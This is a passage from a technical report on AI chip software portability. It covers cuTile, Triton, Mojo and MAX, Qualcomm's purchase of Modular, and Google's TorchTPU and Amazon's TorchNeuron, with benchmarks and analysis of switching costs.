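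A team that moves to another chip can run Helion's search again. Helion supports NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs, and PyTorch has worked with Google on a version for TPUs. But on GPUs, the search covers only kernels that Triton's compiler can produce.

### NVIDIA's cuTile and CUDA Tile

NVIDIA added its own tile programming model, CUDA Tile, to CUDA 13.1 in late 2025. Programmers write kernels in cuTile, a Python language much like Triton, and the compiler turns them into an intermediate language called CUDA Tile IR. NVIDIA's *Intro to CUDA Tile* (2026) presents Tile IR alongside PTX as a second way to compile code for the same GPUs.

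Yadav, Zhao and Kumar (2026), in *Evaluating CUDA Tile for AI Workloads on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs*, compared cuTile with the alternatives on three NVIDIA chips. The table gives speeds in TFLOP/s for multiplying 8,192 × 8,192 matrices and for attention over 4,096 tokens:

| | H100 (Hopper) | RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell) | B200 (Blackwell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication: cuBLAS | 509 | 385 | 1,672 |
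| Multiplication: Triton | 385 | 390 | 1,033 |
| Multiplication: cuTile | does not run | 303 | 876 |
| Attention: FlashAttention-2 | 262 | 335 | 401 |
| Attention: Triton | 247 | 288 | 526 |
| Attention: cuTile | does not run | 179 | 1,007 |

cuTile's attention kernel has only 60 lines, and on the B200 it was 2.5 times as fast as FlashAttention-2. That library predates Blackwell, however, so it is a weak opponent there. On the RTX PRO 6000, the same cuTile kernel reached only 53% of FlashAttention-2's speed. Even within one generation of NVIDIA chips, a tile program's speed depends on how much work the compiler's developers have done for each chip.

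*TileBench* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of operations, 45 in all, on a B200. On average, Triton ran 2.02 times as fast as standard PyTorch, and cuTile ran 1.58 times as fast. cuTile did best on regular kernels that use the matrix units heavily.

NVIDIA published CUDA Tile IR in December 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the code (Gülen, 2025, *NVIDIA open-sources CUDA Tile IR on GitHub*). The release includes the language definition and tools for working with it. The compiler that turns it into machine code for NVIDIA's chips remains closed (Schaap, 2026, *Compiling CUDA Tile IR to multi-core CPUs using MLIR*). In July 2026 Schaap knew of no compiler for any other hardware, so he wrote one for x86 processors as a bachelor's thesis. The programs it compiled ran about as fast as handwritten C++. AMD could build a compiler for its GPUs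 in the same way, but it would again be following a language that NVIDIA controls.

NVIDIA is also connecting Triton to CUDA Tile IR. Users can switch from PTX to Tile IR with one setting, without rewriting their kernels. But NVIDIA warns in *Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* that some operations don't work yet and that kernels run slowly if they calculate an address for every number, as the softmax kernel above does. NVIDIA calls the slowdown temporary and suggests describing the shape of the whole tile instead.

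### Whether Triton removes lock-in

Triton removes much of the lock-in for ordinary kernels. A company's Triton code isn't tied to one chip maker, and most users don't have to write any because `torch.compile` generates it. AMD's version of Triton doesn't use NVIDIA's closed ptxas assembler, so users aren't locked into that either. A new chip maker can write one Triton backend instead of porting thousands of kernels.

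Writing that backend takes a lot of work, though, and can require changes to the language. Meta extended Triton for its MTIA chips, whose processing elements form a grid and exchange data under software control. *Triton for MTIA* (2026) describes a new function, `tl.mtia.get_pe_id`, that identifies the element a kernel is running on, but a kernel that uses this function no longer runs on a GPU.

PyTorch's developers have also stopped relying on Triton alone for the most demanding kernels. They consider it good at simple operations on each number, but for matrix multiplication and attention on the newest NVIDIA chips they are adding CuTe DSL, NVIDIA's low-level Python language, which FlashAttention-4 also uses. One reason they give is that the NVIDIA team developing CuTe DSL has earlier access to new hardware. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that FlexAttention runs 1.2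 to 3.2 times as fast with CuTe DSL as with Triton on work limited by arithmetic. Researchers' Python code stays portable, but these faster kernels run only on NVIDIA chips.

A few slow kernels can determine whether switching saves money. Suppose two chips are equally fast with the best kernels, and matrix multiplication and attention take 70% of a model's running time. If those kernels run at half speed on the rival chip, the job takes 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 = 1.7 times as long, so e is 0.59. At 70% of NVIDIA's price, the buyer would pay 19% more for the same work. If only the other 30% of the work ran at half speed, e would be 0.77 and the buyer would still save 9%.

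Triton has moved much of the lock-in from customers' own code into compiler backends and a few difficult kernels. This helps buyers because AMD or an open-source project can fix a slow backend once for everyone, whereas each company had to port its own CUDA code.

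## Mojo and Modular's portable software stack

Triton hides most of a chip's details, and it falls furthest behind handwritten code where those details matter most, in matrix multiplication and attention on the newest hardware. Mojo, a programming language from Lattner's company Modular, instead lets programmers control each chip's threads, memory and matrix units, and gives them ways to share the rest of the code between chips. Modular has also used Mojo to build its own software for running AI models, so customers need neither CUDA nor PyTorch. Modular had promised to favour no chip maker, but it became part of one in July 2026.

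### How Mojo works

Mojo dates from 2023. According to Modular's *Mojo FAQ*, the company built it for its own engineers, who found existing languages too limited for programming CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators together. Lattner had earlier created LLVM and led the development of Apple's language Swift. An interview with him, Signals and Threads' *Why ML Needs a New Programming Language* (2025), describes Mojo's main idea as a trade-off in which programmers have to deal with hardware details but can package that work and share it.

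Mojo code looks much like Python, with the same indentation, `def` and `for`. Unlike Python, it has static types, so each variable's type, such as whole number or 32-bit floating-point number, is fixed before the program runs. The compiler also tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and frees the memory after its last use.

A Mojo function can take compile-time parameters, written in square brackets, and ordinary arguments, written in round ones. In the call `scale[4](x)`, the 4 is fixed at compile time, while `x` can change each time the program runs. If another line calls `scale[8](x)`, the compiler produces a second version of the function. Kernel authors use parameters for tile sizes, number formats and memory layouts, and the compiler can optimise each version separately. C++ templates do something similar, but Mojo programmers write the compile-time code in ordinary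 Mojo, with normal loops and conditions.

This works well for neural networks, whose layers mostly have fixed sizes. Godoy, Melnichenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mojo* that it is less convenient for scientific programs that refine a grid as they run, because the grid's size isn't known in advance.

Mojo's compiler uses MLIR, like Triton's, and then mostly LLVM. It needs neither NVIDIA's `nvcc` nor libraries such as cuBLAS, because Modular wrote its own kernels in Mojo. The NVIDIA target listed in Modular's developer guide includes a version of PTX, NVIDIA's intermediate language, so Mojo still goes through PTX on NVIDIA chips. It also needs NVIDIA's driver. According to an older page of Modular's *System requirements*, owners of cards older than the Turing generation must also supply a copy of ptxas. Mojo therefore replaces most of CUDA's upper layers but keeps the lowest ones.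 That matters little to someone who wants to move to another chip, which has its own driver.

### One kernel for two kinds of chip

The kernel below adds two lists of 1,024 numbers, either on a GPU or on Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra, a data-centre card for running AI models. It combines a Qualcomm kernel from Reyes, Handa and colleagues (2026), in *Modular and Qualcomm*, with the usual index calculation for GPUs, and omits the imports:

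```
comptime SIZE = 1024

def vector_add(
    a: UnsafePointer[Float32, MutAnyOrigin],
    b: UnsafePointer[Float32, MutAnyOrigin],
    result: UnsafePointer[Float32, MutAnyOrigin],
):
    var start: Int
    var end: Int
    comptime if is_gpu():
        start = block_idx.x * block_dim.x + thread_idx.x
        end = min(start + 1, SIZE)
    else:
        start, end = npu_work_range(SIZE)
    for i in range(start, end):
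        result[i] = a[i] + b[i]
```

The compiler evaluates `comptime if` while compiling for a particular chip, keeps the branch that applies and discards the other. The check takes no time when the kernel runs, and the discarded branch can use features that the chip doesn't have.

On a GPU, the first branch calculates the same position as the CUDA kernel in the first section, so each thread's range contains only that position, or nothing if the position is past the end of the list.

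Qualcomm's chip has no blocks or warps. Each of the four devices on the card has 16 cores, and a core works through a stretch of data with vector instructions, which apply one operation to many numbers at once. The function `npu_work_range` divides the list among the threads. With one thread per core, each would add 64 pairs. The last two lines, which do the addition, are the same for both chips.

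The host program also stays mostly the same. Mojo programmers reserve memory, copy data and launch kernels through `DeviceContext`, an interface Modular first wrote for NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. The launch differs slightly because programmers specify the number of blocks and threads for a GPU, but the number of cores and a choice of threads for Qualcomm's chip.

Demanding kernels share much less code across targets. Reyes and colleagues say that for matrix multiplication and attention, their engineers write an optimised kernel for each target and reuse existing parts where they can. For simpler operations, Modular separates the calculation from the schedule that divides it among threads, so a new chip may need only new schedules.

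Because Mojo gives programmers extra control, they can still make the mistake that turned a sum of 64 into 32 on AMD's wider wavefronts. Mojo supplies the target chip's warp width as a compile-time constant, `WARP_SIZE`, and a loop that starts at `WARP_SIZE // 2` gives the right answer on either width. But the code will also compile if a programmer hard-codes 16 instead.

### Mojo, MAX and the cluster software

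A fast kernel is only a small part of a service that answers users' questions. Modular divides the remaining work between MAX, which runs a model, and Mammoth, which Modular (2025) describes as its distributed serving system. They correspond roughly to these better-known programs:

| Job | Modular | Common alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Writing kernels | Mojo | CUDA C++, Triton |
| Combining operations and running the model | MAX | PyTorch with `torch.compile` |
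| Answering users' requests | MAX | vLLM, SGLang |
| Dividing the service among machines | Mammoth | llm-d |

A developer describes a model to MAX in Python. MAX's graph compiler turns the description into a list of operations, fuses neighbouring ones where it can, and chooses a Mojo kernel for each operation based on the chip in use. The command `max serve` loads the model and accepts requests. Modular also rents out the whole stack as a hosted service, Modular Cloud, which opened to the public in August 2026. One customer, the Chinese AI company MiniMax, uses it to run its M3 model at billions of tokens per minute, according to Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026).

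Companies that adopt MAX for inference give up much of the PyTorch ecosystem. SiliconANGLE's *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade* (2026) reports that Modular offers several hundred ready-made models. A company with an unusual model has to reimplement it for MAX, check the results and maintain the new version. This is also a switching cost, although the company should have to do this work only once, whichever chips it buys later.

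### From GPT-2 to Gemma 4 on Qualcomm's chip

Modular's work on the Cloud AI 100 is a good test of how much of its software is portable, because the chip differs so much from a GPU. Each core has a vector unit and a separate matrix unit. The matrix unit accepts numbers only in a special arrangement called the crouton layout, and rearranging them takes time. Programmers also have to copy data between the large memory and the small on-chip memory themselves, because the chip doesn't rely on caches to do it.

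Modular's engineers began by connecting Mojo to an existing LLVM backend for Qualcomm's processors. A Mojo kernel has typed arguments, such as three pointers to floating-point numbers, but Qualcomm's software passes every kernel one packed list of pointers, so the engineers had to convert between the two. They wrote a short piece of Mojo that inspects each kernel's arguments during compilation and generates the conversion, rather than adding a step to the compiler as engineers normally would.

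The first complete model was GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It first ran about 1.6 times slower than the PyTorch version for the same chip. After roughly three weeks of optimization, Modular's version was 6.7 times as fast as PyTorch's. The team had fused operations to launch fewer kernels, reduced delays in the driver and written a special kernel for producing one token at a time. That task multiplies a matrix by a single row of numbers, and rearranging the data for the matrix unit takes more time than the unit saves, so the new kernel uses the vector unit.

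Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, was a more realistic test. Its weights take up about 60 GB at 16-bit precision, and each device has 32 GB, so the team split every layer across all four devices. Neither the model definition nor the serving software needed changes. But the team had to write many new kernels, including one for attention, and the final speed was about the same as that of the chip's existing software. The large advantage on GPT-2 had disappeared, probably because kernel launch delays take up much more of a small model's running time.

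Later additions went faster. Speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together, took a couple of days to add. It suits this chip particularly well because, with three proposed tokens, the large model multiplies four rows at once, which is enough work to make the matrix unit worth using.

A mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 took a similar amount of time, but putting different experts on different devices would have risked a severe slowdown. That arrangement requires many exchanges between devices, and Qualcomm's communication library sends each one through the host's CPU. Reyes and colleagues therefore split each expert across the four devices. AMD's engineers have the same difficulty when they place experts on different machines. In both cases the cause is communication software, which a portable kernel language does not replace.

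Reyes and colleagues announce that developers will have to rewrite "none" of their software for a new accelerator. This is true for customers who use Modular's models and kernels unmodified. Modular's engineers had to write a lot of code, with regular help from Qualcomm's engineers, and a customer with its own fast attention kernel for NVIDIA would have to write another. The blog post also gives two figures for the time Gemma 4 took, under six months and under three months. Either would be quick for a chip with such a different design.

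### The Oak Ridge study

Godoy and colleagues, most of them at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, provide the most useful independent evidence about Mojo's speed. They wrote Mojo versions of four common scientific benchmarks and ran the same code on an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD MI300A, comparing it with CUDA on the H100 and HIP on the MI300A.

The speed of two of the programs depends mainly on memory speed. The seven-point stencil simulates diffusion, such as heat spreading through a block of metal, by updating each point of a three-dimensional grid from its own value and those of its six neighbours. BabelStream performs five simple operations on lists, which here hold about 34 million numbers each. Four of the operations are copying a list, multiplying a list by a constant, adding two lists, and combining multiplication with addition. The fifth, Dot, multiplies two lists pair by pair and sums the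 results.

The other two depend mainly on arithmetic. miniBUDE estimates how strongly a possible drug molecule would bind to a protein. The Hartree–Fock program calculates how the electrons in a group of helium atoms repel one another. Its threads constantly update shared totals with atomic operations.

The team discarded the first run of each test, to exclude compilation and warm-up effects, and then measured at least 100 more. It did not tune the code for each chip. The table gives Mojo's speed as a fraction of CUDA's or HIP's, so a number above 1 means that Mojo was faster:

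| Program | H100, compared with CUDA | MI300A, compared with HIP |
|---|---|---|
| Stencil, 32-bit | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Stencil, 64-bit | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| BabelStream, first four operations | 1.01 to 1.02 | 1.00 |
| BabelStream, Dot | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| miniBUDE, two settings | 0.82 and 0.59 | 0.38 and 0.38 |
| Hartree–Fock, 64 to 256 atoms | 2.33 to 2.52 | under 0.01 |
| Hartree–Fock, 1,024 atoms | 0.02 | no result |

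Mojo matched HIP on every memory-bound program. This is impressive because Modular had added support for the MI300 series only in June 2025, and the team tested development versions from June and July. On the H100, a profiler showed that Mojo's stencil used 24 registers per thread in 64-bit arithmetic, against 21 for CUDA, and used the on-chip memory less efficiently. Dot was slower in Mojo partly because the CUDA version bases its launch size on the number of SMs, while Godoy and colleagues chose a compromise that would work on both makers' chips.

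They attribute the gaps in miniBUDE mainly to "fast-math", a compiler option that speeds up arithmetic by allowing small inaccuracies. CUDA and HIP have this option, but Mojo did not. This explains the H100 result well enough, since Mojo's speed there lay between CUDA's with the option and without it. It can't fully explain the AMD result, because Mojo was slower than HIP on the MI300A even when HIP ran without fast-math.

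In the Hartree–Fock test with 256 atoms, Mojo took 187 milliseconds on the H100, compared with 472 for CUDA. On the MI300A, it took more than 25 seconds, about 140 times as long as HIP's 178 milliseconds. In the largest H100 test, which also used a more detailed description of each atom, Mojo took 56 times as long as CUDA. Godoy and colleagues suspect an unusual weakness in how Mojo handled atomic operations, but did not find the exact cause. Compiler bugs like this are often easy to fix once found, but a scientist who moved this program from NVIDIA to AMD in 2025 would have had to find the bug first.

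The study combines the fractions for each program into a single portability score. Pennycook and colleagues had proposed using the harmonic mean, but Godoy and colleagues used a later version of the metric based on the ordinary average. The scores were 0.92 for the stencil, 0.96 for BabelStream, 0.54 for miniBUDE and 0.92 for Hartree–Fock. Hartree–Fock matched the stencil despite being more than a hundred times too slow on one chip, because its good results on the other chip raised the average. Godoy and colleagues warn that this score can be misleading. For the test with 256 atoms, the harmonic mean would be about 0.01, a much better guide for someone who needs both chips.

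Mojo has changed a lot since these tests, so the worst figures may be out of date. The study also provides little evidence about language models, because none of the four programs multiplies large matrices on the chips' matrix units.

### Modular's benchmarks

Most of the published figures for newer versions come from Modular, which measures MAX rather than Mojo alone. Modular reported that in early tests with version 25.6, MAX on AMD's MI355X could outperform vLLM on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. In slides presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, Modular claimed that MAX generates images with the model FLUX.1 up to 3.3 times as fast as Diffusers, a popular PyTorch library.

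These comparisons may be accurate, but they change several things at once. The first changes both the chip and the serving software, so it does not show how MAX and vLLM compare on the same hardware. A faster image generator's speedup could come from the graph compiler, the schedule or the Mojo kernels. The "up to" figures also report only the best case, and AMD's experience with DeepSeek V4 shows how quickly such results go out of date.

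Modular also cites outside measurements of its cloud service. Its endpoints ran for several months on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to competing providers, where Modular says they were consistently at or near the top for speed. It says the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found the same. These measurements deserve more weight than Modular's own. They show that MAX can run a competitive service, but a provider's speed also depends on how many chips it assigns to each user.

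Modular says it added support for Trainium, Google's TPUs and Qualcomm's chips with less than a tenth of the usual engineering effort. This is the claim of greatest interest to chip makers, but it is harder to check because the announcement gives no figures for either the usual effort or Modular's own. In the one good example it offers, a small team from another company, HTEC, added the TPU support in a few months, with Modular only assisting.

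### Mojo in late 2026

Mojo is much more mature than the version Godoy and colleagues tested, though several important parts are unfinished:

| Area | Available | Missing or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA and AMD GPUs in production | Trainium, TPUs and Qualcomm's chips, announced in August but not yet in production then |
| AI work | Inference, through MAX | A replacement for PyTorch in training |
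| Libraries | A standard library and a large collection of kernels | A package manager |
| Debugging | A debugger, still in development | Mojo's own profiler |
| Several machines | Serving, through Modular's other software | Distributed programming in Mojo itself |
| Windows | Through Microsoft's Linux layer, WSL | A native version, in preparation with Microsoft |

People can also write Mojo kernels for Apple's GPUs and many gaming cards, but according to the older documentation, these GPUs did not run the main generative models in MAX. NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) does not include Intel's GPUs in its list of supported hardware.

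The lack of a profiler is less serious on NVIDIA hardware, because NVIDIA's tools work with compiled Mojo programs. The lack of training software matters more. A company that trains in PyTorch and serves with MAX must keep two definitions of each model consistent, and it still depends on CUDA or ROCm for training.

Modular released Mojo 1.0 on 11 August (Modular, 2026). Before that, frequent changes to the language had made it hard for outsiders to maintain long projects. Modular now promises that most changes in 1.x versions will only add features, but standard library functions count as unstable unless the documentation marks them as stable. The *Mojo roadmap* in the version 1.2.0 documentation still listed support for asynchronous code as unfinished.

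Python programmers can import a library such as NumPy into a Mojo program, or write one slow function in Mojo and call it from Python. Imported Python code still runs in the ordinary Python interpreter, at Python's speed. Modular once insisted that Mojo would eventually accept all Python code, but its roadmap now says Mojo "may or may not" become a full superset of Python. Support for classes and untyped variables is at least one major phase away.

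A week after version 1.0, Modular published the Mojo compiler and tools under the Apache 2.0 licence. It had open-sourced the standard library in 2024 and MAX's kernels in 2025. Modular said in *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* (2026) that it was not ready to accept outside changes to the compiler, but it invites them in the later roadmap.

MAX is less open. In August, Modular removed a clause restricting which devices people could use it on, and said it would make MAX "source-available", which usually means that people can read the code but need permission for some uses. This also affects Mojo, because programming a GPU in Mojo requires MAX, according to Modular's *System requirements*. In August, people who wanted to change MAX's kernels also had to use a prebuilt compiler rather than one they had built from the published code.

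### Qualcomm buys Modular

Qualcomm, best known for the processors in Android phones, announced on 24 June 2026 that it would buy Modular. It offered 19.2 million of its shares, worth $3.92 billion, which was more than double Modular's valuation in its last funding round. On the same day, Qualcomm presented the Dragonfly AI300, a new accelerator for data centres, and raised its forecast for fiscal 2029 revenue outside phones to $40 billion. Many of the likely customers for its data-centre chips now run their software on NVIDIA's chips.

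Qualcomm (2026) completed the deal on 29 July and said it would keep Mojo, MAX and Modular Cloud as products. Lattner became an executive vice president of Qualcomm, in charge of advanced AI software. His co-founder Tim Davis took over running Modular, according to Modular's forum.

Qualcomm and Modular both promise that Modular's software will stay neutral. Modular says it will keep optimising for many makers' hardware, including chips that compete directly with Qualcomm's. But in its June announcement, Qualcomm (2026) said it wanted both a software layer that works on any maker's chips and the best possible performance on its own new chips from the first day. These aims are compatible in principle, but the same engineers have to pursue both, and they cannot write every new kernel for every chip at once.

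Some of Qualcomm's incentives do favour neutrality. It has a small share of the data-centre accelerator market, so it gains whenever a customer's software stops depending on CUDA. Customers are also unlikely to move to MAX if it runs well only on Qualcomm's chips, because they would still be locked in to one vendor. As long as Qualcomm is trying to win customers from NVIDIA, it benefits from supporting NVIDIA's chips well, because customers can adopt MAX on the machines they already have and buy Qualcomm's later.

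That argument becomes weaker if the plan works, because a Qualcomm with many data-centre customers might prefer that they could not leave so easily. Without publicly breaking any promise, it could add new features for its own chips a few months before adding them for AMD's. That would be enough to lower AMD's speed, the e in the break-even formula, during the months when customers choose their hardware.

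Rival chip makers also have to decide how much to tell Modular. Reyes and colleagues credit regular meetings and detailed hardware documentation from Qualcomm for turning a working backend into a fast one. AMD would have to give similar help to a competitor's subsidiary, possibly before a chip's release, to get equally fast software at launch. Qualcomm's ownership of Modular gives Modular's partners the same reason for secrecy that Lattner blamed for some of OpenCL's problems. AMD appeared on stage at Modular's conference in August. NAND Research, an analyst firm that discloses consulting work for technology companies, considers this encouraging but notes that rivals have not yet had time to test Qualcomm's neutrality.

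Some of Mojo's users wanted a stronger guarantee. On Modular's forum, one called for an independent foundation to control the language, as the Rust Foundation does for Rust. Another replied that developing a language costs money and that large companies had backed successful projects such as Swift and PyTorch. The first user pointed out that PyTorch now belongs to a foundation, and that Qualcomm answers to its investors and is not bound by Lattner's promises. Modular has since said it is working on an alliance in which chip makers, cloud companies and others would help shape MAX. It has not said whether members could overrule Qualcomm.

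The Apache licence offers firmer protection, because Qualcomm can't withdraw the version of Mojo it has already published. If Qualcomm began to neglect other makers' chips, AMD or a group of users could continue developing the language from that code. They would need a good compiler team and either the right to modify and distribute the rest of MAX or a replacement for its graph compiler, runtime and serving software.

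## TorchTPU and TorchNeuron, which move portability up to PyTorch

Modular's MAX replaces PyTorch for running models, but Google and Amazon have kept PyTorch for their own chips. On 20 October 2026, Google released TorchTPU, which runs ordinary PyTorch programs on its TPUs, and Amazon released TorchNeuron, which does the same on its Trainium chips. Neither runs CUDA code, so both are meant for people whose programs contain only PyTorch.

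### How PyTorch finds the code for a chip

PyTorch's dispatcher works like a large table, with a row for each operation and a column for each kind of device. Each cell holds the function that carries out that operation on that device. Take this short program:

```
x = torch.randn(8, 512, device="tpu")
w = torch.randn(512, 512, device="tpu")
y = torch.relu(x @ w)
```

Both matrices are in a TPU's memory, so the dispatcher uses the function in the TPU column for the multiplication `x @ w`. The result stays on the TPU, so `relu`, which replaces negative numbers with zero, comes from the same column. If an operation's cell is empty, the program stops with an error unless the chip maker has provided another way to run it.

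PyTorch reserves a column in its dispatch table, PrivateUse1, for hardware from outside the project. Google and Amazon each fill it with their own functions and rename it `tpu` and `neuron`, respectively. This takes a lot of work, because training also needs a gradient function for most operations. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), TorchTPU covers about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations. This count excludes operations that PyTorch builds from others.

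Even with a full table, PyTorch can be slow on some chips because it normally runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it. This eager execution lets programmers print an intermediate result, or use an ordinary `if` to decide what to do next. NVIDIA's libraries contain ready-made kernels for matrices of many sizes, so eager execution is easy to provide on a GPU. TPUs and Trainium rely on compilers that produce code for particular array sizes, and compiling every small operation separately is slow.

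The chip maker also has to connect a compiler to `torch.compile` and supply its own versions of AllReduce and the other operations that NCCL handles on NVIDIA's chips.

### Why PyTorch/XLA fell short

Google first tried to bring PyTorch to TPUs in 2020 with PyTorch/XLA, named after its TPU compiler, XLA. PyTorch/XLA recorded each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and returned a placeholder for the result. When the program needed an actual number, for example to print it, PyTorch/XLA compiled and ran all the recorded operations together. It could reuse the compiled code only if the program repeated the same operations with the same array sizes.

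This suited the compiler better than the programmer. Google's *Introducing TorchTPU* acknowledges that users had to mark in their source code which parts to compile, compilation was very slow, eager execution was missing, and support for PyTorch's newer ways of dividing work among chips came late.

PyTorch/XLA also required every chip in a job to run exactly the same program. Basile, Ko and colleagues (2026) explain in *TorchTPU* that real PyTorch programs often break this rule slightly. One process, usually number 0, does extra work such as writing a log, and developers had to find and remove such differences.

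Amazon had the same trouble, because it built its 2022 PyTorch software for Trainium on PyTorch/XLA. Hugging Face, which hosts most of the popular open models, maintained special versions of its model classes and training code to hide the complications from Trainium users. It said the old method required thinking like a compiler, according to PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum.

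### TorchTPU

Google started again in mid-2025, this time with Meta's PyTorch team. The goal was to let developers port a program just by changing `model.to("cuda")` to `model.to("tpu")`.

TorchTPU runs operations eagerly by default. A debugging mode also waits for each operation to finish before starting the next, which is slow but shows exactly where an error occurred. Another mode, DeferAndFuse, briefly delays operations and combines neighbouring ones so that the chip reads and writes memory less often. In April, Basile and colleagues reported that combining operations in this way made programs 50% to more than 100% faster than eager execution. Process 0 can now write its log without disrupting the other chips.

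With `torch.compile`, PyTorch records the operations as it does for a GPU, but TorchTPU passes them to XLA instead of generating Triton code. Google's engineers kept XLA because it is good at overlapping calculation with communication between TPUs.

Google tested TorchTPU on the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, and they ran without changes. The list includes language, speech and image models of many designs, so this is strong evidence that TorchTPU can run common models. It is weaker evidence for a company's private model, since popular models are popular partly because they run easily with standard software. The test also didn't measure how fast the models ran.

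For training, Google Cloud's *PyTorch on Cloud TPU* describes a setup for Qwen3 235B, a mixture-of-experts model, that Google has validated on up to 8,192 Ironwood TPUs. According to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google says that training the smaller Qwen3-8B used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical peak arithmetic speed and scaled nearly linearly to 8,192 chips. That percentage is respectable, but it compares TPUs with their own peak and not with NVIDIA's chips.

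In a Google customer story, the Indian AI company Zenteiq.ai raised its output on 1,000 TPUs from 1.47 to 5.97 billion tokens a day by adopting Google's software for routing requests among machines. Zenteiq was already using TPUs, so the gain is not evidence about moving from GPUs.

### Models designed for GPUs

Google says that changing one word won't give the best speed. A model's array sizes, operations and way of dividing work among chips may suit GPUs better than TPUs.

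Basile and colleagues often see models in which each attention head (one of several attention calculations that run side by side) works with vectors of 64 numbers. Current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently when this size is 128 or 256. A vector of 64 fills only half of a matrix unit that takes in 128 numbers at a time. A team can choose 128 when designing a new model but usually can't change the size of a finished one, because it is built into the trained weights and changing it would require at least some retraining.

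Dividing a model among chips raises a similar problem. TPUs are connected in a two- or three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around, and each chip has direct links only to its neighbours. In a typical NVIDIA server, all eight GPUs can exchange data directly. A division that relies on those direct exchanges may send data through several chips on a TPU system. TorchTPU includes a function that matches the division to the physical links, but someone first has to decide how to split the model.

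### A model with its own CUDA kernel

Suppose a company has written a fast attention kernel in CUDA C++, and its PyTorch model calls it as `our_attention(q, k, v)`. If the company changes the model's device from "cuda" to "tpu", the rest of the model can run, but this call fails because the kernel is written for NVIDIA's chips and PyTorch has no TPU implementation of it.

The company could replace the kernel with ordinary PyTorch operations and let XLA compile them. This should give correct results, but it may lose the speed that justified the kernel. It could also look for a suitable kernel in Tokamax, a library for TPUs. If neither is good enough, it has to write a new one in Pallas, a kernel language from Google's rival framework JAX, or in Helion, which also works on GPUs. Google's documentation does not list Triton as an option, so a company that had written its kernels in Triton to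 avoid depending on NVIDIA would probably have to rewrite them too.

Google does this work itself for important models. Its TPU versions of vLLM and SGLang use the standard PyTorch definition of most models but call Pallas kernels for the parts that need the most computing. Amazon's three releases between July and October 2026 added 52 kernels to the library for NKI, its kernel language, many of them for particular models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 (AWS (2026)). PyTorch users benefit from these kernels without writing any, but if a new model needs a different kind of attention, they have to wait for Google or Amazon to write a kernel for it.

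### TorchNeuron

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered TorchNeuron in a private beta in December 2025 (AWS, 2025). The October 2026 release is a public beta. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) shows a training program in which `.to('neuron')` is "the only change", though compiling the model takes one more line.

| | TorchTPU | TorchNeuron |
|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | Open source, in production at some large customers | Open source, public beta |
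| Chips | TPUs | Trainium2 and Trainium3 |
| Changing array sizes in compiled models | The programmer can set bounds, which avoids some recompilation | New compilation for every size |
| Languages for custom kernels | Pallas, Helion | NKI |

The third row affects anyone who serves a language model, because prompts vary in length. Prompts of 700, 812 and 950 tokens would make TorchNeuron compile the model three times. AWS and Hugging Face therefore recommend padding prompts to a fixed length. Padding to 1,024 tokens would let one compiled program handle all three, but it would process 46% more positions than necessary for the shortest. They also recommend reserving the whole KV cache at the start so that its size doesn't change with each token.

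If a standard operation has no Trainium version, eager mode runs it on the CPU and prints a warning (AWS). The program keeps running, but it can become very slow if this happens in every layer.

Numerical differences can be harder to notice. Until the October release, converting a large whole number to 8 bits on Trainium gave the nearest value that fits, while PyTorch on a CPU wraps around, so 300 would become 127 on Trainium and 44 on the CPU. AWS has changed its compiler to match PyTorch. Few models depend on this conversion, but one that did would have given different results on Trainium without an error message.

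AWS's software is also quickly getting faster. The October version of its vLLM plug-in had up to 2.5 times the throughput of the August version when serving OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. But good results still take effort. The speech-recognition company Deepgram reported gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026).

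TorchNeuron is AWS's third PyTorch system for its AI chips, after those of 2019 and 2022 (AWS). Customers who wrote code for PyTorch/XLA now have to change it, because AWS supports PyTorch/XLA only through PyTorch 2.9. Those who rent first-generation Trainium or Inferentia2 chips can't move to TorchNeuron. Customers can therefore face switching costs even if they stay with AWS.

### Amazon's internal view of CUDA

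Amazon's internal documents from 2024, in which it called CUDA the biggest obstacle to its chips, suggest why AWS was willing to start again. In 2023, Trainium's usage rate among AWS's largest customers was 0.5% of that of NVIDIA's GPUs, and Inferentia's was 2.7%, according to Entrepreneur's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance*, which republished a Business Insider investigation. One document said customers' early attempts had "exposed friction points and stifled adoption".

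Meta, Netflix and others would not consider Trainium for training without AWS support for fully sharded data parallel (FSDP), a PyTorch method that spreads a model's weights over many chips and collects each layer's weights only when needed. TorchNeuron now supports FSDP through PyTorch's standard interface.

CUDA was only one reason for the low figures. Some customers told Amazon that Inferentia was slower and less cost-effective than NVIDIA's GPUs. AWS also said GPU use was naturally heavy because it had been installing GPUs for a decade. Snowflake, a large AWS customer, trained its Arctic model on NVIDIA's chips partly because its engineers knew CUDA and an unfamiliar chip might cause expensive delays. A PyTorch backend reduces the risk of such delays only after enough other customers have used it successfully.

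### Who still depends on CUDA

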